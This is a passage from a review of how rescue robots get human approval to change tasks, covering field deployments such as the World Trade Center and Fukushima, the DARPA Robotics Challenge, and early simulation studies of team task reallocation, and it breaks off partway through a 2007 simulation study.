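# Operator approval of task changes by rescue robots: field deployments, competitions and exercises, 2001–2026

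## Who decides when a rescue robot changes its task

Rescue robots are ground vehicles, legged machines and drones that search, inspect and handle equipment in places too dangerous or too tight for people. Crews used them at the collapsed World Trade Center in 2001, one of the first widely known deployments, and later at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A person usually gives the robot a task before it goes in. If something more urgent turns up, a person has to decide whether the robot drops that task, unless its software is allowed to make the change.

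In an invented case, a robot is searching a road tunnel after a collapse and has covered half of its assigned stretch. Its microphone picks up what may be a voice from a side passage outside that stretch. Its supervisor is at the tunnel mouth, several hundred metres back, and the radio link is intermittent. If the robot turns into the passage, half of its stretch stays unsearched, perhaps with someone in it, and the link will probably get worse. If it carries on, the voice may stop before anyone can locate it.

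Turning into the passage would be a task reallocation, which is a change to which robot does which task during a mission. This includes a robot dropping one task for another. A new task can trigger a reallocation, but so can other events. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that also suggests reallocations when a robot fails, a task's requirements change or a task turns out to be risky.

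Planning systems differ in whether they allow a running task to be interrupted. In a test in *Reactive Multi-agent Coordination using Auction-based Task Allocation and Behavior Trees* (2023), six inspection tasks arrived while a team was already at work. The planner added a large constant to the value of the high-priority tasks, which was enough to make agents leave their current ones. The method in *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (2022) rearranges only tasks that have not started, so under that rule the tunnel robot would finish its stretch regardless of what it had heard.

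### Four ways to authorize the change

A robot's planning software can calculate that a side passage is more worth exploring than the rest of the tunnel. Whether it is allowed to act on that result depends on how the designers have divided authority between the software and the operator, the person who commands or supervises the robots during the mission.

The oldest arrangement is the direct command, in which the operator alone decides. For example, an operator who hears a voice over the robot's microphone orders the robot into a passage. In teleoperation, where the operator drives the robot by hand from a distance, every change of task is made this way. Operators also give direct commands to systems that plan for themselves. *HECTOR* (2026) describes a run in which software had split a mission among teams of robots, and the operator then moved robot 21 from one task to a team working on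 another.

With approval before action, the robot or its planner proposes the task change. The tunnel robot sends a message such as "possible voice, side passage, request permission to leave search area" and waits for approval. The operator still decides but no longer has to spot the opportunity.

Under override, the robot acts before the operator decides. It turns into the passage on its own and reports that it has done so, and the operator may then send it back or give it another task.

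With advance permission, the operator or the designers decide before the mission by writing a rule that the robot later applies without asking. For example, a rule could let a robot leave its search area to investigate a suspected voice within 50 metres. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), on software built for underground exploration, includes a rule for lost contact. A robot that has been out of range of its base for more than ten minutes retraces its steps until the link returns. It does not need approval to retreat, and an operator could not give it while the robot is out of range.

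Aviation has close equivalents. In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, Olson and Wuennenberg apply a scale by the aviation researcher Charles Billings. Its modes include management by delegation, by consent and by exception, and autonomous operation under the designers' instructions. These modes match the four forms loosely, especially at the autonomous end of the scale, where Billings allows that human intervention may be impossible, whereas a robot with advance permission will normally still obey an order that reaches it.

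Olson and Wuennenberg also point out that consent is useful only if the operator has the information and time to judge the proposal, and research they cite suggests that this is hard under time pressure. They note that exception removes the wait for approval but may demand even more of the operator, who has to notice what the machine is doing, understand why, and be able to step in.

### What happens when nobody answers

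The four forms differ most when the operator says nothing.

| Form | The tunnel robot, with no word from the operator | How silence counts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Carries on with its stretch | No change |
| Approval before action | Proposes the side passage, then stands still or keeps searching its stretch, depending on the design | A refusal |
| Override | Goes into the side passage and leaves the stretch unfinished | Consent |
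| Advance permission | Does what the rule prescribes; if no rule fits, keeps to its stretch | It has no effect |

A timer can make approval harder to distinguish from override. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a drone simulation with a mode in which the software announced each arming or firing of a weapon and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto it. That was not a change of task, but a tunnel robot could follow the same procedure by announcing the turn and waiting 30 seconds before making it. The operator can object beforehand, as with approval, but silence counts as consent, as with override.

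In other systems, who decides depends on whether the operator can be reached. Aha (2018) explains in *Goal Reasoning* that most agents that can choose their own goals obey the operator's commands and consider other objectives only when the operator is unavailable, and then only within the operator's intent. One of Aha's examples is an underwater vehicle of a kind that may be out of contact for weeks. When it detected active sonar from a vessel it took to be hostile, it broke off its survey and retreated to a safe point, then resumed the survey once the pings stopped. The vehicle had permission in advance, in the form of rules that ranked one goal above another.

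A robot that gets no reply may be unable to tell whether the operator is thinking, is busy with another robot, or has sent a reply that was lost. A lost reply may never arrive. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (Biggie and McGuire, 2022) describes a network in which each robot broadcasts a regular signal to show that it is reachable. When a robot's signals and acknowledgements stop, the software marks it as offline and discards any further message to it. An operator who sends "go back" during that time would have to send it again after the link returns. Until then, a robot working under override can spend a long time on a task the operator has already rejected.

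### Whose priorities the robot serves

At a real disaster, the robot's operator is often not the final authority. An incident commander and staff set priorities for the whole response, which includes medical support and logistics as well as search and rescue. Within a search-and-rescue task force, a robot crew normally belongs to technical search, one specialty alongside rescue, medical care and technical support. According to the International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC), US search-and-rescue task forces operate in support of the local incident command. Their management posts include a task force leader, a safety officer and separate managers for search, rescue and hazardous materials, according to the IAFC.

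In the tunnel, the operator may well be free to steer the robot into the side passage, but the search manager is more likely to decide whether the rest of the stretch can go unsearched. If the robot's discovery means pulling a rescue team out of another part of the tunnel, the decision goes to someone above the search manager. A quick approval on the operator's screen does not settle these questions, and no robot interface can shorten the time it takes to refer them up the chain.

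In November 2024, a fire at a chemical plant in Germany left a damaged reactor holding explosive gas, and a robot had to open a valve so that crews could pump in inert gas. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot task force settled the mission plan that morning in a briefing with the company's crisis management team. During the mission, a member of the crisis team guided the operators, confirmed from the robot's camera images that they had found the right reactor and helped them pick the valve. The operators controlled every movement of the robot but relied on this person's knowledge of the plant to choose the target.

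### Why the link fails

Link loss, a period in which robot and operator cannot exchange messages, is common in rescue work. Building materials absorb and scatter radio waves, and a collapse usually weakens signals further. In *Radio Propagation Measurements During a Building Collapse*, Holloway, Koepke and colleagues left transmitters inside a 14-storey apartment block near New Orleans and measured their signals before, during and after its demolition. The standing block weakened signals by up to 50 decibels, which leaves one hundred-thousandth of the power. For transmitters with most of the building on top of them, the collapse reduced signals by 50 to 70 decibels, and a 70-decibel loss leaves one ten-millionth of the power. The effect varied, and reception improved at some spots after the collapse. A crew therefore cannot tell by looking at a rubble pile where its robot will lose contact.

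Underground, rock, distance and bends obstruct radio signals. Robots can carry small radio relays and drop them as they go, but *CERBERUS* (2022), on a team of walking and flying robots, puts the relays' reliable range at 100 metres in good conditions, such as a straight tunnel. It also cites measurements in which shifting a robot's path by a few centimetres significantly changed the received power. However, each added relay reduces the available bandwidth, as Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *ACHORD*, and a team that insists on staying connected limits how far it can explore. They designed their network expecting robots to go beyond its range.

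A weak link can cause harm even if it never drops. Biggie and McGuire observed that in early rounds of an underground robot competition, large map files crowded out more urgent traffic, including the robots' reports of what they had found. In the tunnel case, the operator might be watching a map slowly fill in while the message about a voice was still queued behind it. To address this, they gave each kind of message a priority number.

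The tunnel robot will therefore tend to need an answer where it is least likely to get one, because new finds come at the far end of the search and a side passage blocks the line of sight. This is the strongest argument for override and advance permission. Loss of contact is also the argument against them, because a robot that changes its task while out of contact leaves the operator with a false picture of which areas have been searched.

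### When the operator is the bottleneck

Even with a perfect link, an operator who must approve each task change before the robot acts can fall behind. In an invented example, four robots each send a request every five minutes, and the operator needs 90 seconds to look at the images, think and reply. That creates 360 seconds of work every 300 seconds, a load of 120%. In an hour, 48 requests arrive and the operator answers 40, leaving eight waiting. Cutting the decision time to 15 seconds, perhaps with a better display or a simpler question, would reduce the load to 20%.

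The operator's load depends on when the five minutes start. If each robot stops until it has its answer and only then begins its next five minutes, one cycle lasts at least 390 seconds and the operator is busy for 360 of them, a load of about 92%. The queue cannot grow without limit, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. But every robot stands idle for nearly a quarter of the time, even if no two requests overlap.

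Researchers have a standard formula for this second version. It estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, as

FO = NT / IT + 1

where NT, neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention and IT, interaction time, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. With 300 and 90 seconds the answer is 4.3, so four robots just fit. Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula leaves out waiting, and added wait time to the interaction time in the denominator. A wait of 35 seconds brings the example down to 3.4 robots.

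The 35 seconds is the average wait in the queue in their own experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Once a participant turned to a drone that needed help, dealing with it took 81.5 seconds on average. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, came when the participant had not noticed that a drone needed help. Including the waits lowered estimates of how many drones one person could manage by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop, 36%, was in the mode with the 30-second veto, so letting the software go ahead by default reduced the effect of the waits but did not eliminate it. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the performance of the operator in the example would fall well before they were busy 100% of the time.

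A low average workload does not guarantee quick answers either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for laboratory robots learning to handle objects, multiplying the number of robots by the share of time each needs a person. It estimates that ten robots would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait. If all four tunnel robots call at once, the last waits one minute for its answer when each decision takes 15 seconds, and six minutes when each takes 90 seconds.

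### What counts as evidence

Simulations give researchers the most control but are the least like a real disaster. Researchers can repeat a run with one thing changed, which is how Cummings and Mitchell separated the three kinds of waiting. But they had only three people at each level of automation, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the pattern of delays is more reliable than their lengths in seconds. Aha's article also covers software that shifts goals between two vehicles in disaster relief. It had been tested only in simulation, without real radio links that could fail.

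Competitions add real robots, real radio problems and logs with times and scores. The best documented is the Subterranean Challenge of the US defence research agency DARPA, which allowed each team a single human supervisor. Its logs can show when an operator intervened and what the robot did next, but they are weaker evidence of how much the intervention helped, because a team gets few runs and a fall can ruin any of them. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which draws on 16 search missions adapted from the challenge, one operator attributed the difference between two outcomes to luck. Competitions also differ from disasters in that their rules fix who may command the robots.

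Exercises involve professional responders and their procedures, but often limit what researchers can measure. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes a German nuclear emergency organization's exercise that the researchers joined as robot operators. They kept notes, photographs, videos and records of informal conversations, and avoided more formal data collection so as not to interfere. Such records help show how crews work and where they struggle, but are a poor basis for estimating how often events occur or how long they last.

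Field reports show better than any other source what people do in real danger. But each describes a single event, usually in the words of people who took part, and relies on whatever records the crew had time to make. At the German chemical plant, the only video recorder on the robot was a low-quality dash cam. Lichtenfeld and colleagues report that poor radio reception ended the flight of an indoor drone meant to give the operators a second view. Another drone was reassigned during the emergency to watch a flowmeter from outside and confirm that the inert gas was flowing. The account explains the reason for this change but does not name the person who ordered it.

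## Robots driven by hand at disaster sites and in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2001–2015

The published accounts of the World Trade Center response in 2001, the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2013–2015 describe no robot that proposed a change of task or changed task on its own. People assigned every new task by direct command. At the World Trade Center, someone above the operator usually decided where a robot should go, and the operator drove it there.

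There are therefore no approvals of task changes to study from these years. The deployments and competition do show how quickly responders wanted a robot redirected and how much an operator could judge from its camera, and any approval would have had to fit within those limits. Crews also lost two robots when the link failed.

### Who chose the next void at the World Trade Center

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, at the World Trade Center. Robin Murphy led one of four robot teams there during the rescue phase, from 11 to 21 September 2001, when there was still a chance of finding survivors. The new Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), led by John Blitch, a retired army officer, coordinated the teams.

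The teams used three models on the rubble. The micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV were shoebox-sized tracked vehicles that received power and commands through a cable. The Solem was larger and faster and was controlled by radio. Operators drove all three by teleoperation, mainly into gaps in the rubble to look for a way down to the basement, where survivors seemed most likely to be. A camera on a pole could see about 2 metres into a gap, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres in.

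Responders called the robots out eight times but used them on only four of those occasions, in eight voids altogether.

| Call-out | Date in September 2001 | Place | Voids searched | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Cedar Street | 2 | micro-Tracs |
| 2 | 12–13 | Tower 1 | 4 | micro-Tracs |
| 7 | 16–17 | Building 4 | 1 | Solem |
| 8 | 18–19 | Tower 2 | 1 | micro-Tracs and micro-VGTV |

For the first two days, a CRASAR crew talked directly to a sector chief or whoever else was in charge on that part of the pile, and that person directed them to a void under the authority of the fire department, the police or the Army Reserve National Guard. After 13 September, the site managers controlled access to the pile, and most robots went in with search-and-rescue task forces working under the Federal Emergency Management Agency. CRASAR then handled requests from the task forces, much as an equipment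 pool would.

The task forces chose the equipment as well as the place. At the end of each shift, the outgoing team briefed the next one on the area, and the incoming team asked for the robots it thought would suit. A task force leader discussed with CRASAR which operators to take. Leaders preferred people with rescue experience because they needed less looking after. CRASAR did not send operators without field experience onto the pile.

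Operators therefore had discretion mostly over what the robot did inside the void. Murphy expected later crews to work like dog handlers. They would carry the robot to a place other rescuers had chosen, put it in, review the pictures with those rescuers, then take it out and move on.

### Minutes of searching, hours of waiting

The average run in a void lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. On the night of 18–19 September, the crew searched for about 13 minutes of a 12-hour shift and spent most of the rest waiting. The record is incomplete because someone recorded over the tapes of the two runs on 12 September, but the runs were so much shorter than a shift that a few missing ones would not change the comparison.

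Much of the waiting was for permission to go onto the pile, not for permission to change a robot's task. Safety rules kept people off the pile for long periods, and search teams sometimes couldn't get onto it for a whole shift. The robot crews stood by at a forward station with their machines switched on until someone declared the area safe.

Once rescuers could work, they had little patience and walked away from the robots on several occasions. CRASAR learned to keep the robots powered up so that the first picture from inside a void came less than two minutes after a search specialist pointed to it. An approval decision that takes an operator 90 seconds would be trivial in a 12-hour shift, but it would use up more than a fifth of an average run and most of the two minutes that rescuers were prepared to wait.

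The Solem made its only run after a crane operator opened up a network of three tunnels in Building 4, one of which seemed to lead towards the subway and a food court. Everyone had to leave before the cranes restarted, which was due to happen in 20 minutes. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the permits for a safe entry would have taken longer than that. The team picked the Solem because it was faster than the tethered robots and more likely to get over the uneven rubble.

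On the night of 18–19 September, a search also passed from one robot to another. Two operators were searching a void in Tower 2 with a Virginia task force when the micro-Tracs broke down after about six and a half minutes. The team switched to the micro-VGTV, which failed after about as long. Two crew members went back to the convention centre that housed the rescue teams, four miles away, to fetch a spare robot, and the crew used its parts to repair both machines. Murphy's timeline does not name the person who ordered the switch to the micro-VGTV, but the choice was probably obvious to everyone there because that robot was already at the void.

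### What happened when the Solem lost its link

The Solem was the only radio-controlled robot used on the pile during the rescue phase. Its signal dropped out intermittently, for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, while the operator was driving it back to the entrance, the connection failed permanently. The crew estimated that the robot was then 9 to 12 metres from the way out. They tried to pull it in by its safety rope, but the rope broke and the robot was lost.

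The Solem had no onboard computer, so it could not act on its own, and its wheel-based distance readings were useless in rubble. It therefore could not have followed a rule like the one in the underground exploration software NeBula, which gives a robot advance permission to retrace its path when the signal fails. Such a rule might have worked here for a robot that could track its own position, since the way back was short and the robot had just driven it. Murphy proposed that every rescue robot have a safety line and that wireless robots, if possible, have a communications cable attached to that line.

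Cables also caused problems. One robot's tether caught on steel reinforcing bars as the robot was returning to street level from a boiler room. The crew got this robot back only because it had found a promising void, so rescue workers shored up the opening, went in to search and picked up the robot on the way.

A tether also needed a second person to handle it. Murphy's colleague Mark Micire analyzed the videotapes and found that the handler pulled on the cable an average of 7.75 times per run to stop it tangling. The handler used it another 9.25 times per run to help the robot over an obstacle or lower it deeper, for a total of more than two actions a minute. A small robot that decided by itself to turn into a side void would have needed the handler's cooperation, so even a task change that the operator approved would have depended on two people.

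### Judging a scene through the robot's camera

At the World Trade Center, operators often could not see well enough to judge a task change if a robot had proposed one. Debris, much of it loose paper, blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. The camera's view was narrow and close to the ground, with no sense of depth. Experienced operators spent about 10% of the tethered robots' running time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled the effect. They told the researchers they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

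The most serious errors were failures to see what was there. One robot filmed three sets of human remains inside a hollow steel beam in Tower 2. Members of the task force watched the video repeatedly but identified only one set, a torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later. Nobody knows how many more the crews missed, because there is no independent record of what was in the voids.

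This weakens the case for approval as a safeguard. If a robot had stopped beside the beam and requested more time there because it had detected something, an operator looking at the same pictures could easily have refused. Murphy attributes part of the difficulty to physical and mental fatigue, which an on-screen request would not relieve. A second look by someone rested helped, but it came after the search was over.

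Software that highlights suspicious colours, heat or movement for the operator already existed in 2001. Researchers had demonstrated it a year earlier on the Urban, a forerunner of the PackBot robot, but could not readily transfer it to the PackBot. The task forces also turned the PackBot down because it was obviously a prototype. Murphy saw more promise in this sort of help than in autonomy. Full autonomous control was unrealistic because the robots had to find their way through cramped spaces with hazards above and below, and undesirable in the near term because rescue workers did not trust it. Murphy also rejected the idea of releasing hundreds of insect-like robots that would report to one operator, partly because rescue organizations have several people check a finding before anyone acts on it.

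Part of that judgement is out of date, because sensors that were too big for a shoebox-sized robot in 2004 have since shrunk a great deal. The point about organization does not depend on hardware, however, and operators went on preferring manual control for years. Texas A&M University (2014), announcing Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics*, lists among its surprises that drone pilots turned autonomy off during disasters. The book covers 34 disasters, including 15 where Murphy took part in the response, and attributes more than half of robot failures to human error. The pilots therefore kept control with people, who caused most of the failures, but this does not show that autonomy would have done better. Robots rarely failed, so the share rests on a small number of cases, and a pilot who switches off an unreliable function may prevent a failure that would otherwise have been counted.

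### The Miami exercise

Researchers from Murphy's group analysed what five robot operators and their teammates said to one another during the search in a 16-hour disaster exercise in Miami (Burke, 2004, *Moonlight in Miami*). The researchers sorted the statements by subject, such as the state of the robot, the surroundings or where to search next, and used them to infer what each operator knew about the situation.

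In the journal article on the same exercise, Burke, Murphy and colleagues report that operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. The operators had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, so they questioned team members who could see it directly and worked out the search strategy with them. The operators who understood the situation best talked more with their teammates about strategy and the robot's location.

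The study covered five people in one exercise, and talk is an imperfect measure of attention, since an operator can concentrate on driving silently. The study also cannot show whether talking improved the operators' understanding or whether those who understood more had more to say. But its main result agrees with the World Trade Center tapes, where the difficulty was also making sense of the picture.

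Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a task for a team and that search crews need a shared understanding of how it works. The Miami exercise supported the earlier finding from New York that one robot needs two operators, even though the average run in Miami lasted less than 15 minutes. CRASAR's researchers divided the work between an operator who concentrates on moving the robot and a "problem-holder" who also minds the cable but concentrates on the search, asking, for instance, whether a shape on the screen could be a survivor.

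This division suggests that the problem-holder should answer if a robot asks to change its task. The driver is watching the next obstacle, while the problem-holder is already weighing what the robot has found against the aims of the search. The Miami crews never tried this, because their robots made no requests. It would also occupy a second person for every robot, making it harder to achieve the hoped-for arrangement of one operator supervising several.

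### How Quince was lost at Fukushima

Ten years after the World Trade Center response, Quince, a tracked robot with a cable, met much the same fate as the Solem. The Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and the International Rescue System Institute had developed it for surveys after chemical, nuclear and similar disasters. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, received it in June 2011. American PackBots had become the first robots to enter the reactor buildings that April. *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, a presentation by a TEPCO engineer (Arahata, 2016), says Quince was the first robot to go upstairs, on 8 July.

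Quince's makers spent two months adapting it for the plant, and one change was replacing its radio link with a cable. They did this because, according to an August 2012 article in Nuclear Engineering International, the robot could not receive wireless signals inside the reactor buildings. The operator steered Quince with a game controller while watching several camera views.

On 20 October 2011, on its sixth mission, Quince reached the top floor of the unit 2 reactor building but got only as far as the third floor on the way back. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its communications cable snagged. A news report at the time, Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor*, says the robot stopped moving before communication failed. Most likely, the snagged cable held the robot in place and then failed, though neither account states this explicitly.

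Without its cable, Quince could do nothing useful. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Over Rough and Smooth*, a trade article about the design, the operator chose the direction and the robot automatically adjusted the angles of its flippers, the movable tracks that help it climb, to suit the ground. This automation helped on stairs but did not choose where to go. None of the accounts mentions a rule for what Quince should do if it lost contact. Even a rule to drive back the way it came might not have saved it if the cable was holding it in place, whereas the Solem had been free to move.

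The replacements went to the plant in February 2012. Arahata lists the main changes: automatic cable winding, a radio as backup and simpler operation. The new control screen also showed the cable winder and how much cable the robot had let out, so operators had a better chance of spotting trouble early. *Athena*, a 2026 paper on a newer rescue robot, also lists the mix of wired and wireless communication as a feature of the Fukushima redesign.

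Thick walls were the reason for using a cable, and they also limited the backup radio. Arahata notes that high-frequency radio did not cover wide areas in the plant and that a climb to the top floor took several hundred metres of cable. If the cable broke deep inside a building, the crew would have to get a transmitter close enough for the radio to work.

All these changes protected the operator's control of the robot, and none let the robot select its next action. That was reasonable for planned surveys, where the priority was to bring back readings from known places in a building that nobody could enter to fetch a broken machine. The replacement robots also carried different equipment, a dust sampler for unit 2 and a 3D scanner for unit 3, so the crew could not freely swap their tasks, whoever had the authority to order it.

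### The DARPA Robotics Challenge and its degraded link

DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge in response to Fukushima to develop robots, most of them humanoid, that could use human tools and move through buildings made for people. At the trials in Florida in December 2013, teams had 30 minutes for each of eight separate tasks. The finals in California in June 2015 put eight tasks on one course with a one-hour limit. A robot had to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight tasks, and South Korea's Team KAIST won with a time under 45 minutes.

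DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link between the operators and the robots. At the trials, the link switched every minute between a fairly good connection and one with a tenth of the capacity and a much longer delay. At the finals, a slow two-way channel of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout. A fast channel carried pictures and other sensor data from the robot to the operators, but while the robot was indoors, this channel opened for only one second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

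At 9,600 bits per second, a connection can carry 36 kilobytes during a 30-second gap, about as much as one small, heavily compressed photograph. An operator could send a short instruction and receive the positions of the robot's joints, but could not watch it move. Steering by joystick from live video, as crews had done in New York and at Fukushima, was therefore impractical for the indoor tasks. Teams had to send the robot instructions for a whole movement, let it finish, and check the result when the next pictures arrived.

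The operators alone chose which tasks to attempt, although the layout of the course largely determined that choice. They also decided when to try again and when to give up on a task. They usually pointed out the important object too, for example by fitting a computer model of a valve to the robot's sensor data. The software worked out how to move the robot's joints and keep it balanced.

The slow channel stayed open throughout, so an operator could always send a stop command. In that respect the contest was easier than the deployments at the World Trade Center or Fukushima. It tested how operators made decisions with old and limited information, but not what a robot should do when nobody can communicate with it.

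### Operator error and the value of automation

Two groups of researchers sat in the teams' control rooms and compared what they saw with the robots' performance. One group, Yanco, Norton and colleagues, studied eight teams for *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (2015) and found that teams did better with fewer operators, more automation and displays that combined data from several sensors.

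This finding seems to contradict the advice on crew size from New York and Miami, but the situations differed. The second person at the World Trade Center handled a cable and helped interpret an unfamiliar scene. Teams at the trials had rehearsed known tasks, and extra operators meant more people to coordinate. The finding is also a correlation among eight teams. Good preparation may have both reduced the number of operators a team needed and raised its score.

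The follow-up study of the finals, by Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), covered 20 of the 23 teams. The teams that did well had balanced the operator's abilities against the robot's, and gave the operator several combined views of the sensor data from different angles. The researchers no longer found that more automation was simply better.

Atkeson and colleagues (2018), who had competed as team WPI-CMU, collected their own and other teams' explanations of the failures in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They had expected the robots to be the problem but concluded that the operators were. Operators were responsible for much of the good performance as well as many of the failures, and they judged that better interaction between operator and robot would be the cheapest way to make the robots more reliable. Teams may be biased in explaining their own falls, though blaming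 their own mistakes was not the most flattering explanation available to them.

If operators make many of the serious errors, requiring their approval does not make an action safe. But many of those errors happened while operators were working through long sequences of commands under time pressure, and a robot that proposes the next step reduces the number of commands a person could get wrong.

### Approving a movement

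Some teams in the challenge had operators approve actions in advance, but only movements. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team's software, which Marion, Fallon and colleagues describe in *Director* (2017), let the operator see a planned movement on screen before the robot made it. For longer jobs, the software worked through a list of steps and paused at certain points for the operator to confirm or correct the plan. An operator could check the proposed footsteps, move one that landed too near an edge and then tell the robot to walk.

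This kind of approval suits a poor communications link because the preview runs on the operator's own computer and only small messages have to cross the link. The robot can stand still while it waits, which for most tasks on the course only caused a delay. The operator also had only to judge whether the movement would work, given where the valve was.

To decide whether a robot should leave a task, the operator has to compare the value of two jobs, one of which may be out of the camera's view. A preview of the robot's path does not help much with that. The DARPA Robotics Challenge never seriously tested this decision, because nothing more urgent came up while a robot was busy with another task. Every team knew in advance that there would be a surprise task and where on the course it would be, but not its details.

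## First trials of robot teams that could reassign themselves, 2004–2015

While crews at disaster sites were still driving robots by hand, several research groups wrote software that divided tasks among a team of robots and reassigned them during a mission. The groups then had to decide which of these choices the software could make alone and which it should pass to a person. Most of the early evidence comes from simulation. The main field test was MAGIC 2010, a contest in Australia where two people supervised the winning team's 14 robots.

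Operators mostly gave these teams permission in advance to reassign themselves, and could override their choices. They rarely approved individual actions beforehand. At MAGIC, they had to approve disarming a simulated bomb, but not the task change that sent a robot to it.

### DEFACTO and the choice of when to ask

DEFACTO, a disaster-response simulator from the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University, put an incident commander in charge of a team of fire engines after a disaster such as an airliner crashing into a city. Each engine had its own software agent, and the agents decided among themselves which engine would go to which fire. They could also hand that choice to the commander, as Schurr, Marecki and colleagues describe in *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005).

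The handover followed a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence laid down beforehand of who tries to make a decision and who gets it next. The researchers compared four:

- The agents keep every decision.
- The commander receives every decision immediately.
- Each agent first tries to take a task by itself and passes it to the commander if it can't.
- The whole team of agents tries first, and the commander receives only the tasks that no engine has taken.

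The first strategy is advance permission, the second is direct command, and the other two combine them. They differ from approval before action because the commander received no proposal to accept or reject, only a fire that still needed an engine.

To choose a strategy, the software weighed the quality of a decision against the cost of waiting for it. For a single decision, the expected value is

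EU = ∫ P(t) × (EQ(t) − W(t)) dt

where P(t) is the probability density of getting an answer at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of that answer and W(t) is the cost of having waited that long. Suppose, for example, that the software can immediately make a decision worth 6 points. The commander's decision would be worth 10, but every minute of delay costs 1. If the commander takes three minutes on average, asking is worth 7 points and the software should ask. If the commander takes five minutes, asking is worth only 5.

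With a whole team, many fires need attention at once, and the model applies a penalty for each unfinished task at every time step. In the model, the commander makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. As engines are added, the value of leaving decisions to the agents therefore keeps rising while the value of involving the commander levels off, so beyond a certain team size the agents do better alone.

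Three volunteers tested this, each spending about nine hours on the simulator. They completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with four, six or ten engines. The score was the number of buildings saved. Involving the volunteer improved the result with four engines, but with ten, for two of the three volunteers, the agents scored higher working alone than under any strategy that involved a person.

For two of the three volunteers, the mixed strategies also saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, although the agents alone did better with each added engine. Schurr and colleagues could not explain the drop. The results show that human input can lower a team's performance, but three volunteers are too few to show how often this happens or at what team size.

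In a separate test, 20 people used a flat map to assign fire engines to two burning buildings, then saw the same scene in three dimensions. After seeing the 3D view, 90% changed their assignment. The researchers do not report whether the new choices were better, but the result suggests that an operator's approval can depend heavily on how the screen shows the scene.

No firefighters took part in these tests. The group demonstrated DEFACTO to police and fire officials around Los Angeles, who liked it, and discussed using it to train the officials' staff. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a training tool for incident commanders. The officials' praise shows interest in the simulator but does not help decide who should authorize a reassignment.

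### RIAACT and disagreements before a deadline

In DEFACTO, once somebody had made a decision, the team carried it out. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe's *RIAACT* (2008) presented a successor of the same name that let the agents question a person's decision and the person question theirs.

At any moment, either the human or the agents hold a decision, and whoever holds it can make it or transfer it. Once one side makes the decision, the other agrees or objects. If it objects, the team can carry out the decision anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. The team earns a reward only if it finishes before a deadline, such as when a fire spreads to the next building.

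The software calculates the best action in each of these situations for every amount of time remaining. In one example, a human decision took 3 seconds on average and an agent's decision took half a second. With more than 3.9 seconds left, the best action was to give the decision to the human. If the human had still not decided with 3.6 seconds left, the best action was to return the decision to the agents, who would decide slightly less well but in time. When the human objected to an agent's decision, trying to resolve the disagreement was worthwhile only with at least 14.8 seconds left, because doing so took 9 seconds on average and sometimes much longer.

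The researchers then tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated human. The human had already made a decision that the agents judged harmful, 8.7 seconds remained, and the agents' objection had a 50% chance of being useful. Over 50 runs per setting, RIAACT saved more buildings on average than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but was still statistically significant, though small, in the hardest setting. Resolution there took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, so only about one attempt in 20 could finish in time.

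RIAACT therefore adds a check on the operator's direct commands, but the paper does not specify how a commander would resolve a conflict with the software. Because the human was simulated, the researchers only had to set how long resolving the conflict took. A real commander would first have to understand why the software had flagged the command, and nobody tested whether that is possible in a few seconds.

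### Overriding three robots in a simulated search

In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (2007), Wang and Lewis tested override with human operators in a more realistic simulator. They recruited 14 people with no experience of controlling robots. Each person supervised three wheeled robots in two 20-minute searches of damaged buildings, with 14 victims in each building.

In the manual search, the operator gave each robot a series of points to drive to or steered it directly. In the mixed search, the robots chose where to explore next and coordinated their plans to avoid covering the same ground. The operator could see a robot's plan and change it at any time. After carrying out the operator's instructions, the robot resumed exploring on its own. The researchers also ran the robots 16 times in each building without an operator.

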